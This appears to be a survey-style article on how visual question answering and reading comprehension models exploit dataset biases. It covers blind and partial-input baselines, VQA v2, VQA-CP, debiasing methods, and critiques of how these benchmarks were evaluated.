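| Jabri and colleagues | options | 52.9% |
| Jabri and colleagues | question and options | 58.5% |
| Jabri and colleagues | image and options | 63.8% |
| Jabri and colleagues | everything | 67.1% |
| Earlier LSTM | everything | 52.1% |
| LSTM of Zhu and colleagues | everything | 55.6% |
| Best earlier model | everything | 62.2% |

Without the question or the image, the network slightly outperformed an earlier LSTM that had both. Given the question but not the image, it also beat a more elaborate LSTM that Zhu and colleagues designed for the dataset, which could focus on particular regions of the image. After correction for chance, the network was about 80% as accurate with the question alone as with both the question and the image.

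The blind score of Jabri and colleagues' network is also 12 points higher than the 46.2% for Zhu and colleagues' blind LSTM. Part of the reason may be that Jabri and colleagues trained their network on wrong options as well as right ones, so it could learn what made-up answers tend to look like. The LSTM was trained only on correct answers.

Another of their experiments shows how specific this learning was to the dataset. They trained the network on VQA and tested it on Visual7W. Both datasets use COCO photographs, but accuracy from the question and options was only 41.1%, compared with 58.5% for the network trained on Visual7W. With the image added, the figures were 53.8% and 67.1%. The image therefore added about 13 points for the transferred network and 9 for the one trained on Visual7W. What the network had learned about using images seems to have carried over better than what it had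 learned about answers.

The benefit of the image again varied with the type of question. Adding the image raised accuracy from 55% to 56% on counting questions and from 64% to 68% on "why" questions. One "why" question was about why the ground was white, and the options were snow, sand, stones and concrete. The image helped much more with questions about what someone was doing, raising accuracy from 63% to 77%.

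Jabri and colleagues offer two explanations for why their simple network did as well as more complex ones. The best models might be those that "cheat" by exploiting the dataset's biases most fully, or all the models of the time might have been so unsuited to the task that they reached roughly the same limit. The image helps little with counting, which fits either explanation. If the first is right, a model that relies more on the image could score lower, which would make accuracy a poor guide to progress.

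### How models used the image when they had it

*Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) examined three models that received the image as well as the question. They included the original LSTM with VGGNet and the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge.

The models first received the image with only the beginning of the question. After half the question, the original model had reached its final answer for 40% of questions, the challenge winner for 45%, and the third model for 49%. With half of each question, the original model achieved 68% of its accuracy on full questions.

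They then took 263 questions that each appeared with at least 25 different images. The original model gave the same answer for at least half of the images on 56% of these questions, and the challenge winner did so on 40%. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the same answer may be correct for most of the images. Workers asked "What covers the ground?" only when the ground was covered with snow, so a model that always answered "snow" would be right. A better measure would compare how often the model's answer changes between images with how often the correct answer does. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh acknowledge that this behaviour is in some sense correct, since training rewards a model for capturing the statistics of the dataset.

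The same caution applies to the models' mistakes. Guo and colleagues found that wrong answers to "how many" questions were mostly "2", "1" and "3", the most common answers in training. They expected a model free of language priors to spread its errors more evenly. But a model that uses the details of a crowded photograph and still can't count the people in it would also score higher by guessing a common number.

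For a more decisive test, Kafle and Kanan used COCO's object labels to create 115,542 questions about whether a photograph contained any people, with "yes" and "no" correct equally often so that guessing the usual answer wouldn't help. The 2016 challenge winner scored 83% on VQA's own yes/no questions but 47% on these. Some drop was inevitable, because always answering "yes" scores 71% on VQA's yes/no questions and only 50% on the new ones. But the winner went from 12 points above that baseline to 3 points below it. Kafle and Kanan blame the biased training data and think the model could have learned the task.

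They also asked the same model which sport people were playing, wording the question three ways for the same photographs. It scored 86.4% on "What sport are they playing?", 78% on "What are they playing?", and only 33.6% on "What are they doing?", which doesn't reveal that the answer is a sport.

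## Two attempts to remove answer priors from VQA

Researchers tried two ways of stopping a question-only model from guessing VQA's answers. First, they collected a second photograph for each question, chosen so that the answer was different. Second, they kept the questions and photographs but divided them differently between training and test, so that the answers a model learned to expect would be wrong. Both methods kept the guessable questions, whereas a later group removed such questions from VSI-Bench.

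### Clipart scenes with the answer reversed

Zhang and colleagues tried the first approach on yes/no questions about VQA's clipart scenes, which are easy to edit. Mechanical Turk workers saw a scene, a question and its answer, and changed the scene as little as possible to reverse the answer. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. The question still had to make sense, so for "Is the woman sitting on a couch?", a worker could not simply delete the woman. Ten other people then answered the question for the new scene.

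A question-only model gives the same answer for both scenes in a pair because it receives the same question both times. If the correct answers are "yes" and "no", it gets exactly one right. It therefore scores 50% on a set of such pairs, however well it has learned the priors, and 0% if a pair counts only when both answers are right.

The blind network's score fell from 78.90% on the original questions to 63.33% when Zhang and colleagues trained and tested it on the balanced set. Always answering "no" scored 63.85%, so the network had learned nothing useful from the wording. Zhang and colleagues attribute the excess over 50% to VQA's scoring rule, which gives credit for minority answers. About a fifth of the balanced test set had no true partner, either because the clipart library lacked something the worker needed, such as rain, or because the ten people's most common answer was not the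 one the worker intended.

Counting a pair as correct only when both answers were right also showed how little some models used the scene. Zhang and colleagues' best model, which looks for the objects named in the question, got both answers right for 9.84% of pairs after training on the original questions and 34.73% after training on the balanced ones. Flipping a coin for each scene would get both right for about 25% of pairs. The 9.84% score is so far below this that the model must usually have given both scenes the same answer or got both wrong.

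### Finding a second photograph

Workers could not edit photographs this way, so to build VQA v2, the second version of the dataset, Goyal and colleagues asked them to search for suitable ones. For each photograph, the researchers used VGGNet's numerical summaries to find the 24 most similar photographs in COCO. A worker saw these with the question and its original answer, and picked one for which the question made sense but the answer was different. For "What is the woman doing?", the worker had to pick another photograph with a woman in it. Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen photograph, and their most common answer became the new correct one. This added about 479,000 photograph-question pairs, bringing the dataset to roughly 1.1 million.

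With more than two possible answers, a question-only model may get neither photograph right, but it cannot get both right. If every photograph for a question q has a true partner, no answer can be correct for more than half of them, so the best possible blind accuracy on q, max P(a | q), is at most 1/2.

Goyal and colleagues trained and tested several models on the old and new data. The new training set was almost twice as large as the old one, so they also tried a balanced training set about the size of the old one.

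| Model | Old training, old test | Old training, new test | New training (old size), new test | New training (full), new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.38% | 24.04% | 24.04% | 24.04% |
| LSTM, question only | 48.21% | 41.40% | 41.47% | 43.01% |
| LSTM with VGGNet | 54.40% | 47.56% | 49.23% | 51.62% |
| Co-attention model | 57.09% | 50.31% | 51.88% | 54.57% |
| 2016 challenge winner | 60.36% | 54.22% | 56.08% | 59.14% |

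The challenge winner's accuracy fell from 60.36% to 54.22% when only the test set changed. Goyal and colleagues conclude that models had been exploiting the old priors. The new test is also harder visually, because each added photograph resembles the original, and this could explain some of the drop. But the question-only LSTM, which does not use the images, lost 6.8 points, so the weaker priors alone could account for a drop of this size.

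Training on the full new dataset brought the winner's accuracy back up to 59.14%, partly because it had more examples to learn from. It then led the question-only LSTM by 16 points, compared with 12 on the old data. This lead is a better sign of progress than accuracy, which was slightly lower than on the old data.

The pairs were again a stricter test. The co-attention model, which learns which words and which parts of the photograph to emphasise, answered correctly for both photographs in 13.5% of pairs after training on the old data and 17.7% after training on the new, balanced data. The share of pairs in which it failed to distinguish the photographs, giving both the same answer, fell from 59.9% to 49.4%.

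Goyal and colleagues also hoped that balancing would make it easier to tell good models from bad ones. In the 2016 challenge, the top four entries differed by 0.15 points on yes/no questions but by 7.03 points on questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor numbers. If all the entries had learned the same yes/no priors, their yes/no scores would be similar even if some used the image much better than others.

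### Why the blind score stayed at 43%

About 135,000 questions, or 22% of the original dataset, never got a second photograph because workers reported that none of the 24 options was suitable. Sometimes the relevant object was so small that similar-looking photographs didn't contain it. In other cases the alternative was rare, such as a banana that wasn't yellow, so the strongest priors were among the hardest to balance. For about 9% of the questions that did get a second photograph, the new workers' most common answer matched the original one.

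These failures raise the limit on blind accuracy well above 50%. About 43,000 of the 479,000 pairs fail because both questions have the same answer, which leaves 436,000 true pairs. Suppose a blind model correctly answered every unpaired question, both questions in every failed pair and one question in every true pair. It would be right on 135,000 + 86,000 + 436,000 = 657,000 of 1,093,000 questions, or about 60%. Partial credit for minority answers would raise this further.

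A blind score of 43% is therefore well within the limit. The score fell only slightly from 48% because pairing mainly hurts a model that was right more than half the time, and the question-only LSTM was that accurate only on yes/no questions. The scores below come from *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017).

| Question-only LSTM | VQA v1 | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
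| Yes/no | 79.05% | 67.95% |
| Number | 33.70% | 30.97% |
| Other | 28.81% | 27.20% |

Accuracy fell by 11 points on yes/no questions and by less than 3 on each of the other two types. A photograph of two dogs must be paired with one showing a different number, but a photograph of three dogs may well be paired with one showing two, so "2" can remain the most common answer. According to Guo and colleagues, its share of the "how many" answers in the training set fell only from 31% to 27%. If "how many" questions were paired as often as other questions, "2" must be the answer for roughly a fifth of the photographs added for them.

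Answers did become more varied overall. Goyal and colleagues measured the entropy of the answers to each type of question, which is zero when all the answers are the same and rises as they spread out. Averaged over question types, entropy increased by 56%. VQA v2 weakened the priors considerably, but a model could still gain by learning the priors that remained, because the training and test sets had much the same answer frequencies.

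### Different priors in training and test

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues addressed this second problem with VQA-CP ("changing priors"). They made one version from each edition of VQA, using only the training and validation questions because the official test answers were secret. They changed only how the photographs and questions were split between training and test.

They first grouped questions with the same opening words and the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" went into one group if both answers were "white", but the dog question went into a different group if its answer was "black". The algorithm then went through the groups as follows.

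1. Put the current group in the test set, unless it is already in the training set.
2. List the words in the test groups' opening phrases and answers that no training group contains yet.
3. Find the unassigned group that covers the most words on this list, and put it in the training set.
4. Repeat until the test set has about a third of the data, then put all remaining groups in the training set.

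Suppose the first group consists of "what sport" questions with the answer "skiing". It goes into the test set, and the words "what", "sport" and "skiing" go on the list. A group of "what sport" questions with the answer "tennis" covers two of the three words, so it might go into the training set next. "Skiing" stays on the list until the training set gets a group with that answer to another type of question, such as "what is the man doing". A model can therefore learn what skiing looks like, but it never sees "skiing" as the answer to a "what sport" question during training.

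The second and third steps worked well. In the version made from VQA v2, 99% of the distinct words in the test questions, excluding words such as "is" and "the", also appear in the training questions. The 1,000 most common training answers cover about 96% of the test answers. Unfamiliar vocabulary therefore explains little of the change in the models' scores.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Drop (points) |
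|---|---|---|---|
| Question-type prior | 32.06% | 8.76% | 23.3 |
| LSTM, question only | 43.01% | 15.95% | 27.1 |
| LSTM with VGGNet | 51.61% | 19.73% | 31.9 |
| Neural Module Network | 51.62% | 27.47% | 24.2 |
| Stacked Attention Network | 52.02% | 24.96% | 27.1 |
| 2016 challenge winner | 59.71% | 36.33% | 23.4 |

The question-type prior should score zero, because the most common training answer for each question type is never the correct answer to a test question of that type. It still gets a few points because the people who answered the questions sometimes disagreed.

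The challenge winner fell from 77.91% to 41.01% on yes/no questions, but only from 51.76% to 40.57% on questions in the "other" category, so it had kept some of its ability to use photographs. Its yes/no score was well below the 50% expected from guessing. This means that the wording still predicts the answer, but the model has learned to predict the wrong one.

VQA v2 lowers the best possible blind accuracy by distributing the answers to each question more evenly. VQA-CP leaves the test answers skewed, so P(a | q) can be as uneven as before, but makes the training set a poor predictor of them. A blind score of 15.95% on VQA-CP therefore does not show that the questions require the image, because someone who knew how the test set had been made could still answer many of them without it.

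The yes/no questions are an especially harsh test. If "yes" is correct for one question type throughout training, the only other answer available for the test is "no". A model could reasonably infer that the answer to such questions is always "yes". Agrawal and colleagues expect a model that uses the image to resist this inference, since the image contains the evidence. People would presumably resist it, but they have also learned about such questions from outside this training set.

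Agrawal and colleagues also designed a model, GVQA, to rely less on priors. One part takes the photograph and the question without its opening words, and lists what it detects, such as "black", "dog" and "furry". Another part takes the whole question and predicts the kind of answer required, such as a colour. GVQA then picks the detected item of that kind. It scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 24.96% for the Stacked Attention Network it builds on, but scored about four points lower than that network on VQA v2.

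### Training against a question-only model

Other researchers kept existing models but changed the training. They used a question-only model to detect what could be predicted from the question's wording alone, then discouraged the full model from learning it.

Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, set the two models against each other. They attached a small question-only network to the list of numbers into which the full model converts the question, and trained it to answer as well as it could. At the same time, they adjusted the conversion to make the full model succeed and the question-only network fail. In effect, the conversion minimises

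full model's error − λ × question-only network's error

where λ sets the strength of the second aim. If λ is too large, the list loses even the information that a "What color" question needs a colour as its answer. Ramakrishnan and colleagues added another term that rewards the full model for being more certain of its answer than the question-only network is.

They tried this on Up-Down, a stronger model that represents a photograph as a set of regions containing objects. Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose only from 39.74% to 41.17%. Yes/no accuracy rose from 42% to 65%, but accuracy on "other" questions fell from 46% to 35%, so the method seems to have removed useful information about the question as well as the priors. In *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, Grand and Belinkov (2019) give an example of this side effect from their own model, which answered "beach" to a question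 that called for an animal.

Another approach leaves the question's representation alone and changes how much the model learns from each example. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a simple model that sees only the question type. They then train the main model together with it, multiplying the probabilities that the two assign to each answer a:

combined(a) ∝ main(a) × question-only(a)

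The symbol ∝ means the products are rescaled to add up to 1. Training improves the combined prediction by adjusting only the main model. After training, the researchers discard the question-only model and test the main model alone.

For example, suppose "yellow" and "green" are the only possible answers to a question about the color of bananas. The question-only model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the untrained main model gives them 0.5 each. The combined probabilities are then 0.8 and 0.2. The training loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.

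| Photograph | Loss, main model alone | Loss, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Green banana | 0.69 | 1.61 |

Learning that bananas are usually yellow does little to improve the main model's combined prediction with the question-only model, which already supplies that information. Learning to recognise a green banana improves it much more. The main model must give "green" a probability of 0.8 just to raise the combined probability to 0.5.

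*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar method. Its question-only branch produces a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, and the main model's scores are multiplied by these numbers during training. In the paper's banana example, this lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06 for a yellow banana and raises it from 0.69 to 1.20 for a green one.

RUBi raised the accuracy of its base model on VQA-CP v2 from 38.46% to 47.11%. All of the improvement came from yes/no and number questions, while accuracy on "other" questions stayed at 43.2%. On VQA v2, where the priors still help, RUBi lowered accuracy by about two points. Cadene and colleagues also tried the much simpler method of sampling the training questions so that the answers within each question type were equally common. This alone reached 42.11% on VQA-CP v2, slightly more than Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method had achieved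 with Up-Down.

Clark and colleagues' simple product raised accuracy only from 39.18% to 39.93%. The product is justified only if the question type and the rest of the input are independent once the answer is known, which is often untrue. In an experiment with artificial data, the main model learned to cancel out the question-only model when it could detect that this model was unreliable. The researchers therefore let the main model learn how much weight to give the question-only model on each example. This raised the score to 48.69%, and a penalty that kept the weight from falling to zero raised it to about 52%.

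They set the strength of that penalty to the value that did best on the test set. They acknowledged this as an important caveat, and noted that earlier researchers had also tuned on the test set. VQA-CP had no official validation set, and it was difficult to make one because questions held out from the training set would have the same priors, and so would favour models that relied on them.

### Guessing the reverse of the training answers

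*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) argues that much of the apparent progress on VQA-CP came from exploiting how its test set was built. Answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test set, and vice versa, so a method can score well by avoiding the usual training answer, whether or not it learns anything from the image. Researchers who tune settings on test scores may produce such a method unintentionally.

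Teney and colleagues also criticise how researchers checked that their methods still worked under ordinary conditions, which was usually to train a second copy of the model on VQA v2 and test it there. VQA v2's yes/no answers are roughly balanced, so a method that reverses the training priors has little to reverse and loses little accuracy. A better check is to hold out some VQA-CP training questions and test the same trained model on them. Teney and colleagues held out 8,000.

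To show how easy the test was to exploit, they devised some deliberately useless methods. The simplest uses only the opening words of the question. It counts how often each answer occurred with those words in training, then picks an answer at random with probability inversely proportional to its count. If the training answers to "is there" questions were "yes" 90 times and "no" 10 times, it would answer "yes" 10% of the time and "no" 90%.

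Another method trains Up-Down normally, then discards the model's highest-scoring answer to each test question and gives the second-highest. A third, closer to the published methods, trains Up-Down on the questions with their real photographs and with random ones, and penalises correct answers when the photograph is random.

| Method | Test, overall | Yes/no | Number | Other | Held-out training questions, overall |
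|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down, trained normally | 38.82% | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% | 64.73% |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | 41.17% | 65.49% | 15.48% | 35.48% | – |
| RUBi | 47.11% | 68.65% | 20.28% | 43.18% | – |
| Clark and colleagues, with penalty | 52.01% | 72.58% | 31.12% | 46.97% | – |
| Random guessing, reversed | 31.81% | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 24.35% |
| Up-Down, second choice | 40.61% | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% | 30.90% |
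| Up-Down with random photographs | 55.37% | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% | 54.24% |

Reversed guessing ignores the photograph and most of the question, yet it beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. Answering with the Up-Down model's second choice instead of its first nearly doubled its yes/no accuracy, because when only two answers are plausible, rejecting a wrong first choice leaves the right one. Neither method is useful on ordinary questions, as the held-out scores confirm.

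The random-photograph method had the highest overall score in the comparison, but it lost more than ten points on the held-out questions. Most of this loss would not have shown up in the usual check, which is to retrain the method on VQA v2. When Teney and colleagues did this, the method scored 57.24%, less than three points below normal training.

The objection is much weaker for "other" questions. They have so many possible answers that rejecting the common ones rarely leads to the right one, and reversed guessing scored almost zero. The published methods in the table range from 35% to 47% on these questions, compared with 44% for Up-Down. Some of them may therefore use the image slightly better, but they started from different implementations, so a difference of three points is hard to interpret. A version of the random-photograph method with a smaller penalty raised accuracy on "other"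 questions by two points but lowered it by about two points on held-out questions of the same type.

Teney and colleagues advised researchers using VQA-CP to concentrate on "other" questions and to test the same trained model on questions held out from the training set. They did not recommend abandoning the dataset, but for future ones they suggested several test sets that differ from the training data in different ways and degrees, since a method designed for one known reversal could not match all of them.

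### Transformers on VQA-CP

Later models used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and many were first trained on large collections of images and captions before being trained on VQA. This raised scores on both but did not close the gap between the two datasets. *MUTANT* (Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) compared one such model, LXMERT, with Up-Down.

| Model | VQA v2, overall | VQA-CP v2, overall | VQA-CP v2, yes/no | VQA-CP v2, other |
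|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | 63.48% | 39.74% | 42.27% | 46.05% |
| LXMERT | 74.16% | 46.23% | 42.84% | 55.51% |
| LXMERT with MUTANT | 70.24% | 69.52% | 93.15% | 67.17% on number questions; 57.78% on other |

LXMERT scored much higher than Up-Down on "other" questions but barely higher on yes/no questions, which suggests that it extracted more information from the photographs but still learned the misleading priors.

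MUTANT, Gokhale and colleagues' own method, adds about 679,000 altered examples to the training set. Their software removes objects from photographs, changes objects' colours, or rewords questions, and updates the answer to match. If it removes one of three people, the answer to "How many people are there?" becomes "two". They point out that the method doesn't use knowledge of the test answers. But the altered examples probably restore some combinations of question type and answer that VQA-CP was designed to keep out of training. This would explain why LXMERT gained 50 points on yes/no questions and only two on "other" questions. Adding the missing examples is a sensible way to train a model, but it makes VQA-CP a weaker test of whether the model can answer correctly without them.

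Researchers were still testing new models on VQA-CP in 2022, when Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues published *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*. They trained several versions of two transformers, ViLBERT and ALBEF, on each dataset, and all of them scored 22 to 26 points lower on VQA-CP than on VQA v2. The best version of ALBEF, pretrained on 14 million images, fell from 72.1% to 49.6%. Without pretraining, it fell from 61.4% to 36.6%. Pretraining raised the VQA v2 score by about 11 points and the VQA-CP score by 13, so it reduced the drop by only about two points.

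Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the models still relied too much on training priors, and their main experiments support this. They trained models on one visual question dataset and tested them on others, and accuracy fell in every case. After training on VQA v2, ViLBERT often answered "2" when the correct answer in another dataset was "1". Priors explain only part of these losses, because the datasets also differ in the wording of questions and the form of answers. But the test answers were not deliberately reversed from those in training, as they are in VQA-CP, so a method could not succeed by reversing the training priors.

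VQA-CP is less suited to large pretrained models that answer zero-shot. Its test set misleads only models that have learned from its training set. For other models, it is just a selection of VQA v2 questions, many of which they may be able to guess from priors learned elsewhere.

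## Five reading comprehension datasets tested with questions alone and passages alone

The VQA paper reported question-only scores for its dataset. Many reading comprehension datasets were published without such scores, even though researchers were competing for the highest accuracy on them in hundreds of papers. In 2018, Kaushik and Lipton ran the missing question-only baselines, along with passage-only baselines, on five popular datasets.

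### How the five datasets ask their questions

Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) generated the bAbI dataset in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* with a simulation resembling a text adventure game. Characters move between rooms and pick things up, while a program describes the events using templates and works out the answers. Each of the 20 tasks is meant to test one skill. In one story from task 18, which is about size, a football fits in a suitcase, the suitcase fits in a cupboard, and a box is smaller than the football. The system must answer "Will the box fit in the suitcase?"

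Three of the datasets use fill-in-the-blank questions. *The Goldilocks Principle* (Hill, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Children's Book Test, which removes a name, a common noun, a verb or a preposition from the sentence after each passage. One such sentence is "She thought that Mr. ____ had exaggerated matters a little." The candidates include Baxter, Cropper, Esther, fingers and spite, and the answer is Baxter.

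The CNN dataset comes from *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* by Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015). They removed one entity, such as a person or a place, from each of the bullet points that summarise news articles. The system has to find the missing entity in the article. They replaced every entity with a meaningless marker, such as "ent212" for Jeremy Clarkson, and reshuffled the markers each time a model loaded an item.

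*Who did What* (Onishi, Wang and colleagues, 2016) uses pairs of news articles about the same events. Each question is the first sentence of one article with a person's name removed, and the passage is the other article. The other names are not masked. In one question, Tottenham's manager may let a player leave if "the Bulgaria striker" is unhappy, and the options are Robbie Keane and Dimitar Berbatov.

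For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) asked crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight the answers. A system has to mark where the answer starts and ends in the paragraph (span selection) rather than choose from answer options. For "What causes precipitation to fall?", it should select "gravity".

### Removing the question or the passage

For the passage-only baseline, Kaushik and Lipton reassigned the questions at random but kept each passage's correct answer. For the question-only baseline, they randomised the passages. When a model had to pick its answer from the passage, they used gibberish that contained the candidate answers.

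The tests used three models. The key-value memory network stores pieces of the passage and retrieves those that best match the question. The Gated Attention Reader goes over the passage several times, giving more weight to words that seem relevant to the question, then adds up the weight on all mentions of each candidate answer. QANet, which was among the best models on SQuAD at the time, selects a span of the passage as its answer.

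| Dataset | Model | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, task 18 | Key-value memory network | 93% | 91% | 53% |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | Key-value memory network | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Who-did-What | Gated Attention Reader | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | Gated Attention Reader | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1) | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

F1 gives partial credit when the selected span shares some words with the correct answer.

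### Why bAbI stories give away their questions

bAbI has a vocabulary of only 150 words, and a task typically involves four people, six places and three objects. On task 18, a model can probably memorise which things fit inside which. Four objects form only 12 ordered pairs, so 1,000 training questions would cover each pair about 83 times. If the objects' relative sizes rarely change between stories, the model doesn't need the story. An LSTM that Weston and colleagues gave both the story and the question scored only 52% on this yes/no task, so a low full-input score doesn't show that a task is hard to guess.

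Questions about a person's location are much harder to guess without the story. The question-only model scored between 15% and 18% on several of these tasks, about the same as guessing at random among six places.

The passage-only model did better on many tasks, getting at least half of the questions right on 14 of the 20. It scored 86% on task 2, which asks where an object is. In the example story, John is in the playground and picks up a football, and Bob goes to the kitchen. The football is the only object, so a model that has learned what task 2 asks can work out the missing question. The model scored 85% on task 7, which asks how many things someone is holding. The example for that task mentions only one person.

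On four tasks, the passage-only model roughly matched or beat the model with full input. Both scored 94% on task 13 and 100% on task 20, so adding the question did not improve an already high score. On task 3, the passage-only model scored 60% and the full-input model 39%. Weston and colleagues had reached 100% on that task with a memory network that learned during training which sentences mattered. The full-input model's low score is therefore a failure of the model, and the passage-only model's lead is weak evidence of how much the task depends on the question.

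### Blanks that grammar can fill

In the sentence about Mr. ____, the word "Mr." rules out almost every answer except Baxter and Cropper, so a person who has not read the story has about an even chance of getting it right. Missing verbs and prepositions depend even more on the surrounding words.

The key-value memory network scored higher on verbs without the passage than with it, but it was a weak model. Hill and colleagues had already published better question-only scores, as well as human scores, when they released the dataset.

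| Answerer | Names, question only | Names, with passage | Verbs, question only | Verbs, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.0% | 81.6% | 71.6% | 82.8% |
| LSTM of Hill and colleagues | 40.8% | 41.8% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| Key-value memory network | 29.1% | 35.0% | 55.7% | 52.5% |
| Gated Attention Reader | 50.6% | 74.9% | – | – |

Without the passage, the LSTM scores 81.3% on verbs, which is far above either of the memory network's scores and nearly as high as the score of people who have the passage. The LSTM's result is therefore better evidence that a model can fill most of the verb blanks from the sentence alone. The passage still raises people's accuracy by about 11 points on verbs, but by only 3 on prepositions.

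The choice of model matters more for names. The passage raises the memory network's accuracy by 6 points and the Gated Attention Reader's by 24. (The gap printed in Kaushik and Lipton's table is 17.5 points, which doesn't match the scores beside it.) Testing only the memory network would suggest that the passage hardly matters for names, although it raises human accuracy by about 30 points. The Gated Attention Reader's question-only score beats all but one of the machine results on names that Hill and colleagues reported, including those of models that had the passage.

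Given only the passage, the reader scored 40.8% on names. Much of this score probably comes from counting, because always choosing the candidate that appears most often in the passage scores 33.5%.

Kaushik and Lipton also tested whether a model needs all 20 sentences of the passage. They gave either the complete passage or only its last sentence to a memory network that stores whole sentences. With only the last sentence, the network's accuracy rose from 22.6% to 22.8% on names and from 34.1% to 37.9% on prepositions, but fell from 48.8% to 45.0% on verbs and from 31.6% to 24.8% on common nouns.

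They conclude that the last sentence is enough for comparable accuracy with some models. The limit to "some models" is important because this version of the network made poor use of the passage. It scored 22.6% on names, lower than the 29.1% the other version scored with no passage. Hill and colleagues had also found that memory networks did badly on names when they stored whole sentences, and much better when they stored a few words around each candidate. In the Baxter example, the last sentence of the passage is "Esther felt relieved", which doesn't help choose between Baxter and Cropper. Giving the Gated Attention Reader only the last sentence would have been a more informative test.

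### Names that a model can recognise

Onishi and colleagues tried to make the answers in Who-did-What hard to guess. They chose four simple strategies, such as picking the first person in the passage or the person it mentions most often. They then discarded 49.9% of the questions to bring each strategy's accuracy down to about the 32% expected from random guessing. The Gated Attention Reader still scored 52.2% from the passage alone.

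Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the model memorised facts about particular people, which is possible because the names are unmasked. For example, a model that has learned that Berbatov is Bulgarian can answer the Tottenham question without the passage. It is less clear how such facts help a model that has the passage but not the question. Such a model might learn what sort of people tend to be the answer.

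The options may also reveal part of the missing question. Onishi and colleagues listed the people in the passage but left out anyone the question named. In one item, the passage mentions Augusto Pinochet, Jack Straw, Ricardo Lagos and Eduardo Frei, but the options include only the first three. A model could infer that the question mentions Frei, who was then the president of Chile. This makes Lagos, the president-elect, a good guess, and he is the right answer. The model may also have combined several weak clues, since making each of the four strategies useless by itself doesn't make every combination useless. Masking the names and repeating the passage-only test would show how much the result depends on recognising people.

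### What masking did for CNN

Hermann and colleagues replaced the entities in the CNN dataset with markers such as "ent193" to prevent guesses based on general knowledge. Their example is a headline about a bra "that helps you beat breast X", which a reader could complete with "cancer" without seeing the article, but not with the correct marker.

Kaushik and Lipton thought masking might explain why accuracy fell so far when they removed the question or the passage. They judged CNN the most carefully designed of the fill-in-the-blank datasets they tested. Correcting for chance changes the comparison with Who-did-What. A CNN test article has 24.5 entities on average, so random guessing would score roughly 4%.

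| Chance-corrected score | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who-did-What | 51% | 14% | 30% |
| CNN | 77% | 22% | 36% |

CNN's partial-input scores are higher than those for Who-did-What after this correction. The gap on CNN is wider only because its full-input score is also higher. Masking the names stops models from using what they know about the entities, but models can still count how often each entity appears, a shortcut that Onishi and colleagues had suppressed in Who-did-What. Always choosing the most frequent entity in the article scores 33.2% on CNN, not far below the passage-only model's 38.3%.

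The question-only score of 25.6% is harder to explain, since the markers mean nothing without the article. Marker frequency might explain this score too. If the gibberish repeated each marker as often as the real article did, the Gated Attention Reader could still have favoured the common ones, and the score would then include some information from the passage.

A dataset that requires both the question and the passage may still not require much reading. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, built a classifier that scored each entity on eight kinds of features, such as how often it appeared, how early it appeared and whether the words next to it matched those next to the blank. The classifier reached 67.9% accuracy on CNN, higher than any of the neural networks that Hermann and colleagues had tested. Removing the word-matching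 feature lowered accuracy the most, from 67.1% to 60.5% on the development set.

Chen and colleagues then read 100 of the questions themselves.

| What the question required | Questions |
|---|---|
| Matching the words around the blank | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase in one sentence | 41 |
| Using a partial clue, such as a shared word or idea | 19 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 |
| Unanswerable because of errors in the masking | 8 |
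| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 |

Only two questions required information from several sentences. Matching a bullet point to a sentence uses both the question and the passage, so neither the question-only nor the passage-only baseline can detect this matching. Feng and colleagues warned about this limitation.

Masking also caused some errors. The software meant to link mentions of the same person gave "Kate Middleton" and "The Duchess of Cambridge" different markers, so a model that chose the wrong marker was scored as wrong even though it had found the right person. About a quarter of the sample was unanswerable or very hard, so Chen and colleagues doubted that accuracy could rise much above 75%. Kaushik and Lipton's full-input score of 77.8% is therefore probably close to the limit, and the weak-model problem on the Children's Book Test doesn't arise here.

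### Why SQuAD's question-only score is so low

In the question-only test, QANet scored 4.0 F1 on SQuAD and selected exactly the right span for only 0.6% of questions. Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed" and noted that selecting a span forces a model to consider the passage. That requirement also makes the question-only score hard to interpret.

The fake passages contained the answers to all the relevant questions, in random order, with random words in between. SQuAD has about 4.6 questions per paragraph. If the relevant questions were those about the same paragraph, a model that could tell the answers from the filler and picked one at random would get an exact match about 22% of the time. QANet's score of 0.6% suggests that it usually couldn't find any of the answers. QANet may have learned little from the questions, but this test could hardly have shown it if QANet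 had learned more.

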